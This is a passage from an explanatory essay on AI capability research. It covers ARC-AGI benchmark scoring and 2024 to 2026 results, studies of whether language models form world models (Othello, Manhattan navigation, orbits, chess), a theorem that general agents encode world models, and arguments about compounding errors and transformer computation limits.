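Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline. Reasoning does not count as an action. If the baseline is 10 and the model takes 20 actions, it earns 25% for the level. The official test stops the model at five times the baseline, in this case 50 actions, where it would earn 4%. Later levels have more weight, so in a five-level game the last level counts for 5/15 of the total and the first for 1/15. A model that finishes only the first three levels, each in twice the baseline, gets 0.25 × 6/15, or 10%. The cap of 1.15 lets a good level make up for a slightly poor one, but no game can score above 100%.

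The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's count, then changed the rule because one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. The baseline excludes people who gave up on the level, so it is a higher standard than the typical performance of everyone who tried.

The announcement's statement that "Humans score 100%" means that at least two people finished each game. In the published data, only 145 of 342 attempts at the public games (42%) solved the whole game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

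### The record from 2024 to 2026

On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview of the reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. At prices ARC Prize later revised, the runs cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would solve one for about $5. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles.

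Chollet considered o3 a breakthrough, though not general intelligence. He argued that a bigger GPT-4 would not have achieved the same result, and that o3 could recombine what it knew while working on a new problem. The foundation's 2026 paper reports that base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March of that year. This is fairly strong evidence for the critics' view that predicting text is not enough, but it does not apply to systems that add reinforcement learning and written reasoning.

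ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for about a year longer. The winner of the 2025 contest, which limited computing power, scored 24%. Late that year, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at 81 cents a puzzle, and 54% at $31 a puzzle when run in software that made it check and revise its answers. Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% in June 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning contest score had risen to 91.25% by December.

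Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster. Every leading model scored below 1% when it launched on 25 March 2026. The later results below are percentages from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
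| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

Claude Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten before, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The set-up used to score GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 preserved their private reasoning between moves, but the one used for GPT-5.6's official test in July did not. In the standard set-up, OpenAI's best score was 7.8% in July, 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November. The rise is smaller on this comparison but still very large for four months.

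### How the earlier models failed

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* details what went wrong. Staff used coding agents to compare 160 replays and reasoning records with written solutions to the games, and people checked the findings by hand.

In the most common failure, the model made a correct observation but did not work out how the game worked. In the game cd82, Opus had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to turn the container and then dip it to copy the target.

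Both models also treated unfamiliar games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about matching keys, as if it were the arcade game Breakout, and wasted moves as a result.

A model could complete a level while misunderstanding the game. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The next level required the real mechanic, pushing shapes into matching places, and Opus never recovered from its error. ARC Prize found that Opus tended to commit to a wrong explanation, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one but did not act on it.

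These are recognisable failures of learning, but the test set-up may have contributed to them. OpenAI found that the standard set-up deleted GPT-5.6's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and brief notes. The set-up also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move might also fail to develop a theory of the game. Lost reasoning explains abandoned ideas better than it explains Opus's confident false ones, which survived from one move to the next.

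### Fewer actions than people

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, played very differently. It kept notes in a compact notation that it made up for each game. In one game with adjustable mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to plan a sequence of changes, where 8 and 10 stood for colours. Other notes recorded the positions of controls or the player's location and direction. With this notation, Astra separated the facts that mattered from the thousands of cells on the screen, which GPT-5.5 had struggled to do.

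With its reasoning preserved, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, because a model might have to explore much more to solve a game. It found instead that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

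This result is direct evidence against the claim that language models can learn only from enormous numbers of examples. Astra used fewer moves than a typical successful player, so it could not have found the rules by trying every possibility. Its parameters did not change, and it held what it learned in its notes and reasoning, so the result does not show that it could retain a skill for months.

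### What near-perfect scores establish

ARC Prize regards Astra's result as a step change in ability and as progress towards generalisation, but not as proof of general intelligence. Whether the rise counts as a jump depends on the measure and set-up. ARC Prize's caution about general intelligence is consistent with what it said at the launch, before any model had done well. It defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and the games test only a small part of that range.

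The format also makes learning easier than it often is elsewhere. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and nothing moves while the player thinks. Some games hide information. In the last level of ls20, for example, fog covers everything outside the player's surroundings. But the rules stay fixed, and the game signals when a level is complete. In a laboratory or a business, the same action may have different effects on different days, and success may take months to recognise.

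Cost is a weaker objection than it first appears. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. People were much cheaper, but the fee paid mostly for their time, and ARC Prize puts the electricity equivalent of the brain's energy at less than a tenth of a cent per game. Machines can also cost far less to run. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that an agent using an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. But Frieder built that agent for the contest, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's.

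A more serious concern is that models may have been trained on similar tasks. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, perhaps by accident. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours ARC uses for particular numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. In Chollet's formula, such training raises P and lowers G, so the same score indicates less intelligence.

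The DeepSeek and Inkling models in the table fit this explanation, scoring over 90% on ARC-AGI-1 but under 6% on ARC-AGI-3. If solving the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles required a general ability to learn new rules, the models should have scored higher on ARC-AGI-3. The gap means that a high score on ARC-AGI-1 is no longer good evidence of efficient learning in general. It does not prove that the models practised on ARC-like puzzles, because the ARC-AGI-3 games also require other abilities, including exploration and keeping track of many moves.

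Companies could also have generated games like those in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize made this harder by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones, and outsiders do not know what Astra trained on. If Astra had little practice on similar games, it learns unfamiliar rules about as efficiently as people do, at least in small, orderly worlds. If it had a lot of practice, its efficiency is weaker evidence of how it would cope with something new.

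Under a broader criterion that Chollet proposed in December 2024, general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027, will instead test whether AI can invent new ideas. Many people would find that hard too, so a model could fail the new test without doing worse than an ordinary person.

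## World models: what they are and whether language models have them

Critics who say that language models lack a world model use the term in different ways. LeCun means a system that predicts the effects of actions, while Marcus means a stable record of facts about particular people and things. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators. Zhu defines it broadly, as a learned representation of some of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Almost any capable network has a world model by that definition, so debating whether language models have one requires narrower definitions.

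### Four senses and one chess position

Suppose White has a king on e1, a knight on c3 and a bishop on c1. Black has a bishop on b4, and d2 is empty. White may not move the knight, because it blocks the diagonal between Black's bishop and White's king. A world model would supply something different here under each sense of the term.

| Sense | What it supplies in this position |
|---|---|
| Simulator | The next position, given this one and the move "bishop from c1 to d2" |
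| Situation map | An internal record of what stands on each square, which a researcher can decode |
| Fact store | A lasting entry for each piece, still right many moves later and easy to correct |
| Causal model | The answer to "Could the knight move if there were a pawn on d2?" (yes, because the pawn would shield the king) |

A system can have one of these and lack another. A program that applies the rules to any position it is given is a perfect simulator, but it has no fact store if something else has to keep the position between moves. Someone who has never learned chess can keep a flawless record by copying every announced move onto a board, without knowing whether the next move is legal. A network's internal activity may show all four pieces on the right squares while the network still plays the knight to d5. A simulator trained only on strong players' games may predict ordinary positions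 well but get the pawn question wrong, because it has learned which moves usually follow rather than what makes them legal.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that next-token prediction can produce a situation map comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps in a line. Because a disc may change colour many times, a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

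*Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li et al., 2023) trained a small GPT-style network on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check for memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained a new network on the rest. The new network still made almost no illegal moves in games with that opening.

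They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer got 1.7% wrong, compared with about a quarter on an untrained network.

The most important experiment tested whether the network used this map. The researchers changed the internal activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its prediction. If the network used the map, its predicted moves should be the legal moves on the altered board. The change reduced the average difference between the predictions and that board's legal moves from 2.68 squares to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

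Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later explained why linear probes had failed. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With those labels, linear probes read the board with over 99% accuracy, and adding a simple vector to the network's activity flipped a disc in its internal representation. So at least one network trained only to predict the next token formed a representation of a board it never saw and used it to choose moves. Othello is a very small domain, though, and 20 million random games cover it unusually well.

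### Space and simulation in ordinary language models

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for an internal representation of space in Llama 3.2, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters. They wrote short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes recovered the relations from the model's internal activity almost perfectly. The researchers then reduced this activity to the three dimensions that best captured the relations. In that space, the direction for "above and left" was close to the sum of the directions for "above" and "left". Across four such diagonals, the average angle between the direction and the sum was 6 degrees.

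In the model's full activity, the gap was 67 degrees, so the geometry describes only a small part of how the model represents these phrases. That part could still affect the model's answers. To test this, Tehenan and colleagues added the vector for a relation to the model's activity just before it answered a question about an object's location. The answer changed to match in all 100 trials for "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", in 62 for "in front" and in only 5 for "behind". They scored success by matching words, so the test can't show whether the vector moved an object on an internal map or just made a word such as "left" more likely. The Othello intervention was a stricter test, because one flipped disc had to change a whole set of legal moves.

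A static map of space also does not show what happens next. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as simulators of five text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld), adventure games (TextWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). The simulator receives the history and the agent's latest action, such as opening a drawer, and has to write the environment's reply. For each of the first four environments, the researchers recorded between 40,000 and 70,000 sessions with GPT-4o as the agent, and fine-tuned two small open models on them.

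The table gives the percentage of the simulator's replies that exactly matched the real environment's. The last column instead covers whole sessions. An agent completed tasks in the simulator, and the researchers replayed its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the replays by the agent's usual success rate in the real environment, so a ratio of 1 means that actions chosen in the simulator succeeded as often as those chosen in the real environment.

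| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Replay ratio, fine-tuned Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0 | 99.9 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1 | 98.6 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1 | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 56.7 | 79.1 | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 48.9 | – |

These are good results for a model with 7 billion parameters. They did not depend on memorised rooms, since agents' success rates in the ALFWorld simulation stayed close to the real ones even with new layouts and room types. The TextWorld figure understates accuracy, because several wordings can describe the same state. But in ALFWorld and SciWorld the simulator received a full description of the starting state, possibly including things the agent could not see, so it had much less of the hidden situation to infer.

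Small errors matter over long sessions. If mistakes were independent and any one of them ruined the session, a simulator that was right 79% of the time would get through ten steps about one time in ten. The WebShop ratio of 0.67 is much better, so many of the simulator's errors must have been harmless. Li and colleagues traced most of the remaining drift to search results, which the simulator could not reliably generate. When they supplied real search results at the start, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

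Drift also occurred when agents behaved differently from those in the training sessions. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent than GPT-4o, had a ratio of 0.49 with a SciWorld simulator trained only on GPT-4o's sessions. Training the simulator on sessions from several agents raised the ratio to 0.81. The study is good evidence that the standard architecture can learn to simulate orderly environments, but weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such a simulator, because the untuned models were right much less often.

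### New York without a coherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed how a network can predict almost perfectly without a coherent model of its world. They started from an idea behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. Suppose two taxis with the same destination reach the same corner, one by driving north and then east, the other by driving east and then north. Every route now open to one is open to the other. More generally, let L(s) be the set of valid continuations of a history s. Two histories s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state exactly when L(s₁) = L(s₂).

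This gives two tests, which the researchers call compression and distinction. For compression, a network with the right map should allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. For distinction, when two histories lead to different states, it should find the continuations that are valid after one but not the other.

Checking only whether a model's next token is valid can fail to reveal that it has no world model. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. The researchers prove that perfect next-token prediction would guarantee a correct world model of this kind, but their example shows that nearly perfect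 prediction guarantees very little.

For the main experiment they used the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned journeys into lists of directions and trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next one. One training set held shortest routes, one held shortest routes after random changes to the streets' lengths, and one held random walks through the city. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. The other results are percentages:

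| Training routes | Legal next turn | Corner read by a probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% detours | Valid routes with 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Altered shortest | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

To create detours, the researchers replaced some of the network's chosen turns with other legal turns and let it continue. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

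They also tried to draw a map from each network's directions. The drawing procedure kept the true intersections and used real streets wherever it could. Even so, the random-walk network's map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When the researchers added errors to true routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan, so mislabelled turns alone would not have produced the network's map.

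The detour results are the most telling, because they show a practical harm and how heavily it depends on training data. Shortest routes never include a wrong turn followed by a recovery, so training on them did little to teach the network the streets that only a lost driver would need. The random-walk network failed the compression test half the time but still coped when half its turns were detours. The scoring may partly explain this, because it counts a turn as allowed if the network gives it more than a 1% probability. A network could therefore fail by giving slightly too high a probability to a turn it would almost never take.

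The same pattern appeared in Othello. A network trained on championship games did badly on compression and distinction, and failed immediately after detours. One trained on random games did well on all three tests. Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models of the time on puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on treating equivalent sets of clues alike.

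### Kepler, Newton and the orbits of planets

A network that has learned how a world works should be able to use that knowledge on a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by giving a trained network a small amount of data from a new task and looking at how it fills in the rest. A network that has learned the underlying state should give similar answers for similar states. The researchers call this an inductive-bias probe, but unlike the probes that read a network's internal activity, it examines what the network learns next.

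They trained a network of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions explained over 99.99% of the variation. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of planet and sun and r is the distance between them. The network's force predictions were poor. When they used software to search for the formula that best described these predictions, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not include the distance. The same software found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

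The researchers concluded that the network had learned piecemeal rules instead of Newton's mechanics. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that this was partly because of how the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Before training, the network's representations of neighbouring positions were therefore no more similar than those of distant ones, and even after training it represented space only roughly. Without accurate distances, the network would struggle to compute a force that depends on them.

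Liu and colleagues instead gave a network continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make it more robust. With 100 past positions to work from, it encoded the dimensions of each planet's ellipse almost perfectly. This is Kepler's description of an orbit. When they limited it to two positions, it encoded the force almost perfectly, as Newton's description requires. The reason is visible in the equation for a short time step Δt:

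r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The two known positions give every term except the last, so the network has to compute something equivalent to the force.

This reply changes what the first experiment shows. A network that fails to find Newton's laws may still have found structure, because an ellipse is a compact and correct description of these orbits. The long-memory network also predicted distant positions better than the Newtonian one. But an ellipse describes only undisturbed orbits, whereas a law of force also applies if another star passes by. Liu and colleagues suspect that this difference matters for generalising far from the training data, though they did not test it. Their evidence comes from linear probes, which show that the networks encode these quantities but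 not how the networks would use them on a new task.

### Chess against an adversary

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested only whether chess networks choose legal moves, which avoided the question of which internal description counts as correct. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every possible legal sequence of moves. They trained 24 networks, each with 86 million parameters, on random games or on games played by people and chess programs. In ordinary tests, the networks with the largest training sets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

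The researchers then played White against each network from 1,000 openings. Their strongest adversary picked the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to some illegal reply. The adversary succeeded if the network ever made an illegal move. It did so in at least 97% of games against the networks trained on random games, and in about 39% against one trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

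That network looked much safer mainly because its games stayed in familiar positions. The success rate rose to 67% when each side first made 10 random legal moves and to 86% when each made 30, and none of the 24 networks was sound.

A success rate measured over whole games makes errors look more frequent than a rate per move. Even so, a network that was right on 99.9% of moves would get through 75 moves without an error in 93% of games if its errors were random. The adversary did far better than chance because the errors were concentrated in positions it could find. Many networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest game in the training data. The length of a game does not affect which moves are legal in a given position (apart from a few rules about repetition and castling), so these networks were not choosing moves from the position alone.

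### What a probe finds and what a network uses

The chess study also bears on an old objection to probes, which is that they may find information that a network contains but doesn't use to produce its answers. A powerful enough probe may even compute the answer itself from the list of moves. Linear probes reduce the second problem but not the first.

Balogh and Jelasity trained a linear probe to read the board from each network's last layer, then used an adversary that chose moves to make the probe as inaccurate as possible. This adversary was weak, sometimes weaker than letting the network play White as well. When it did force an illegal move from a network trained on a large dataset, the move was legal on the probe's board in only 2% to 19% of cases. So the information that the move was illegal was usually available inside the network, which made the move anyway. Training networks to output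 the board alongside their moves barely helped.

This is strong evidence that readable information can go unused, but it does not overturn the Othello-GPT result. The chess study probed only the last layer, where the move is mostly settled, so an earlier layer might still have used a representation of the board. The Othello researchers changed the network's activity partway through the computation, and its choice of moves changed. That is better evidence that a network uses the information than the accuracy of any probe.

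Even if Othello-GPT uses its internal board, it might not compute that board with a single rule that works anywhere, as a person would. A 2024 analysis on LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argued that the network relies on many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. For example, if a player has just taken one corner and a certain line of discs is present, a rule might mark those discs as flipped. In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues report something similar in their own Othello networks, which kept enough of the board to predict the next move but lost some of the rest. When they trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed board often had squares wrong but still gave exactly the right set of legal moves.

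The two descriptions are partly compatible, because many local rules can together update a single map that the rest of the network uses. If the rules covered every case correctly, nobody could distinguish them from a unified model by behaviour alone. The difference appears in rare cases, where a general rule still applies but a local one may be missing. The tests with detours and the chess adversary revealed many such gaps. These results support the critics' view of small networks trained on a single kind of sequence. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, which are far larger, learn from much more varied data and can write out a position before choosing a move.

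### Marcus and the missing record

In a June 2025 essay, Marcus defined a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of the things in some part of the world. He contrasted language models with older software, in which a chess program has an explicit board and a bank has an entry for each account. He argued that a language model has no such record, so it can state the rules of chess and then make illegal moves, or contradict well-known facts about a famous person. In his view, more data would not fix this, because the design does not separate a record of the facts from the patterns of language.

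The Othello map does not refute Marcus, because the network rebuilds it from the list of moves and keeps nothing once the game is over. The compression results support him more directly, since a system that consulted one record of the current state would treat two equivalent histories alike. But illegal moves and false statements are failures of reliability and do not show that a model has no stable representation at all. Marcus's chess example also concerns the model on its own. Surrounding software can store the board position, and models can keep their own records, as GPT-6 Astra did with its symbolic notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games. If outside records count, engineers can add the missing part that Marcus has identified, and if not, he needs a further argument that the record must be inside the network.

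### Why a general agent must encode a model

The experiments leave open whether general intelligence needs a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it does not, because an agent can observe the world directly and react to it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions an agent with sufficiently general abilities must encode a simulator.

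They assume a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the chances of each outcome never change, and every state is reachable from every other. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its permitted rate of failure. The theorem states that anyone who can observe the agent's choices for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

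|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the truth. Longer goals and fewer failures make it more accurate.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a push opens a stuck door with probability 0.3, and an observer who does not know this number wants to learn it from a robot. The observer gives the robot a choice of two goals. Both require it to press a button first and then push the closed door ten times. With the red button, the robot succeeds if the door opens at most r times, and with the blue button, it succeeds if the door opens more than r times. The button it presses reveals which goal it is pursuing.

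If r is 2, the red goal succeeds with probability 0.38 and the blue with 0.62, so the best robot presses blue. If r is 3, the red goal succeeds with probability 0.65, so it presses red. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives the estimate 0.3. A robot that sometimes fails may choose wrongly when the two goals are almost equally likely to succeed, which makes the switching point less precise, but it can still be found. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a complete simulator.

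Some of the theorem's assumptions can be relaxed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and agents that see only part of their world. Richens and colleagues also trained agents in an artificial world with 20 states. These agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's main condition, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate world model from them. The model became more accurate as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

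The theorem has other, more serious limits. It implies nothing about an agent that pursues only immediate goals, and Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at such goals without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. An agent can also satisfy the theorem while being ignorant of rare events. If P is 0.001 and the other values are as before, the permitted error is almost five times P.

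The theorem supports the critics' premise that general intelligence needs a world model, at least in the sense of a simulator. It doesn't support their premise that today's language models lack one or that scaling can't supply it. It also doesn't show that these models have one, because nobody has shown that they meet the required standard across all the goals the theorem covers. The shortest-route taxi network would fail that standard if a goal included a detour. An agent that met the standard could still be a bag of heuristics, because the proof concerns the information in an agent's choices, not how the agent stores or uses that information.

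The theorem does not guarantee a causal model either. Suppose a factory's pump speed and pipe pressure always change together. Richens and colleagues point out that the same transition probabilities are usually consistent with either of two such variables causing the other. An agent could therefore run the factory well without encoding whether the pressure would fall if someone disconnected the pump.

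## Planning and long chains of steps

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting their consequences. A simulator, in the sense used in the last section, supplies the predictions, but a planner must also compare possible sequences and find one that reaches the goal.

Blocksworld, a toy problem that AI researchers have studied since about 1970, shows how planning differs from reacting. A robot hand moves one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A system that takes whichever step immediately achieves part of the goal might put B on C. This leaves A under both blocks, so the system has to undo the move. A system that plans ahead moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

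A system could also succeed in Blocksworld by recalling a recipe, which is to put every block on the table and then build the tower from the bottom up. This always works, although it sometimes wastes moves, so a valid plan does not prove that the system planned. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that people often mistake general knowledge about plans for a plan that would work. For example, a language model's wedding plan may seem workable only because nobody checks whether each step leaves the next one possible.

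### Compounding errors

LeCun (2024) argued on a lecture slide that autoregressive language models "are doomed", because they generate text one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

LeCun argued that the probability of an auto-regressive LLM's answer being correct shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer, and that only a major redesign would fix this. He repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

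The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a task. If p is the probability of getting one step right, the number of steps a model can complete with overall success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

The table also supports the optimists. Raising per-step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 would barely show on a test of single steps, yet it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that small gains in accuracy can therefore sustain rapid growth in the length of tasks that models complete, which the evaluator METR tracks.

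Both readings assume that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that no error is ever repaired. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra and treats the main question as whether these assumptions hold. The assumption about repair matters most, because a model can make a mistake, correct it and still give a correct answer. If a model gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, lasting errors occur on 0.1% of steps. The 50% point then moves from 69 steps to 693, although the model is no better at any single step.

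### Models misled by their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested how errors behave in practice with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the researchers name one or more words, and the model must look up their values and add them to a running total. Since the researchers supply both the plan and the knowledge, any failure is a failure of execution, meaning carrying out the plan.

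The first tests used models with up to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest got the first turn almost perfectly right, but even the best model had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. When every earlier answer was right, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the more new mistakes the models made, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the most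 likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors includes more errors. Larger models were no less susceptible. A formula that assumes a constant error rate is therefore too optimistic for models that behave this way.

Reasoning models did not have this problem. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Reinforcement learning may be the cause, because it rewards success rather than likely continuations. Another possibility is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh.

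Finally, the researchers measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If errors were independent and uncorrected, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. Adding numbers is far simpler than most real work, which involves many possible actions, some harder than others. But all these models generate text token by token, and their limits differed by a factor of hundreds, so token-by-token generation alone cannot have set those limits.

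### Fixed computation per token

Another objection is that a network can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to answer. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system that takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Some yes-or-no questions require far more computation than others, but the model takes about the same time to produce the word "yes" for all of them.

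*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) states this objection mathematically. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in the class TC0 when it has to answer immediately. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision.

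TC0 contains the problems that a particular kind of circuit can solve. Each gate in the circuit receives zeros and ones and outputs 1 if the number of ones reaches a set threshold (or, in some gates, stays below it). As the input grows, the circuit may become wider, within limits, but not deeper. Many tasks are in TC0, including multiplying two numbers and adding up a long list of them. The theorem therefore does not explain why models fail at long multiplications or running totals.

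Other tasks seem to require working one step at a time. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone reads out a long list of swaps. The effect of each swap depends on where the previous ones left the ball, and most theorists believe that no fixed number of parallel layers can handle lists of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal include general planning among the problems outside TC0. But no known method, human or machine, solves every planning problem in a reasonable time.

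The theorem also concerns perfect solutions to problems of unlimited size, so a large transformer may handle every case of practical size. More importantly, the theorem covers only a single answer. Merrill and Sabharwal note that the proof does not apply to a model that reads its own earlier output.

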